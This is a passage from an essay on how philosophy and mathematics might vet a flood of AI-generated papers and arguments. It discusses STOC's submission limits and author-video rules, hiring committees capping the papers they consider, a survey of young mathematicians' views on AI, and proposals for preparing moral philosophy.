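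But in mathematics digestion comes after verification, so a bad talk doesn't make a theorem false. In ethics nobody has verified the premises, and a speaker could give an excellent talk in favour of either definition of harm. Philosophers could make the rule stricter by asking speakers to present the best case for the rival definition too, and letting its supporters judge the attempt. This would be a good test of whether a speaker understood the dispute, but someone could pass it and still defend the wrong definition.

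### Limits on volume

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027 the organizers expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more if they did nothing. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes this to AI, which now lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding either the problem or the field.

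The organizers introduced several rules as an experiment. Each author may appear on at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI but must disclose it. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

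STOC still received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the year before. The rules may have prevented an even larger number, but most authors would probably have submitted fewer than five anyway.

Hiring committees face the same flood. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on. Under the proposal, committees would also test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for instance with a talk at the blackboard. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts points out that many European institutions already judge people on about three papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations.

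Philosophy journals would have good reason to set limits too. Suppose 20 of the 100 papers a journal receives are good by professional standards, and its referees, like the careful judge of AI arguments, accept 90 per cent of the good papers and 10 per cent of the rest. If AI adds another 900 weak papers, the share of accepted papers that are good falls from 69 to 16 per cent, even if the extra work doesn't make the referees less accurate.

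A limit works only where someone controls entry. Many people will get moral arguments from chatbots, and no editor can restrict how many a chatbot offers. Limits also give editors an excuse to exclude conclusions they dislike. If a conference rejects a correct proof, the author can still have Lean check it, but a philosopher whose unpopular argument never gets published has no comparable way to show that it is correct. A cap on papers per author is safer in this respect than a cap on topics, because it applies equally to all conclusions.

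### The people who do the judging

All these practices take skilled people's time, and many young mathematicians are unhappy about what AI has done to their work. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

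Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) also reports that AI had made 77 per cent of the survey's respondents feel less motivated to do research and 10 per cent more motivated. Fifty-five per cent disliked the use of AI for research and 31 per cent liked it.

Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The answers also describe plans, and many of these people may stay. On the other hand, nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers.

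The survey also asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if digestion became the main creative task. DeepTech reports that more than half would rather leave. One respondent doubted that anyone would pay for digestion on a large scale. Another, whom several professors had asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". But one respondent was fairly relaxed because they had always mainly wanted to know the answers.

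Caring more about understanding than about being first may not protect philosophers from this. According to DeepTech, the young mathematicians' most common reasons for doing mathematics were also understanding and beauty, with solving problems third.

Losing many researchers would be more serious for moral philosophy than for mathematics. If many mathematicians left, a proof assistant's kernel would still reject invalid proofs, although fewer people could check that a formal statement was the intended one. Moral philosophy has nothing that would take over the departing philosophers' share of the checking.

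People may also become worse at judging arguments if they stop producing their own. One respondent who had begun asking AI to explain difficult papers found it harder to work through the next one unaided. Another had missed obvious observations because the AI had not suggested them, and wrote that it is hard to look for a sixth idea when one already has five. People who judge moral arguments need to be able to notice what is missing.

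One respondent's partial remedy was to give doctoral students small problems even when ChatGPT could solve them. Philosophy departments could do the same with objections and counterexamples. This would slow research, but some of those students would later have to judge what AI writes.

### What people could prepare now

Philosophers could begin the library with a few dozen disputed terms, such as "harm", "consent" and "manipulation", and have supporters of each definition approve its wording. They should do this before a powerful AI system gives a verdict, because afterwards people will judge each definition partly by which side it helps. Starting early would help less with older disputes, such as the one about animals, where many people already know which definition suits them.

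Researchers could also record what people think about cases such as the calf, the hen and the sleeping dog before AI advice has changed many opinions. They should include people with different moral views, ask for reasons as well as verdicts, and vary the order of the cases. If they kept some cases unpublished, developers could not train models on them. Comparing later answers with these records would show whether opinions had changed, but not whether they had improved.

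Philosophy journals could try requiring authors to explain their argument and its best rival, starting with a few papers to see whether this identifies authors who don't understand what they submitted.

Scientists can already investigate the factual premises with AI's help. They can study how much distress pigs feel while carbon dioxide makes them unconscious, or how far ahead a cow can anticipate events. If a method of killing turns out to hurt, premise 2 is false for it, and people have a reason to change the method whichever definition of harm they prefer.
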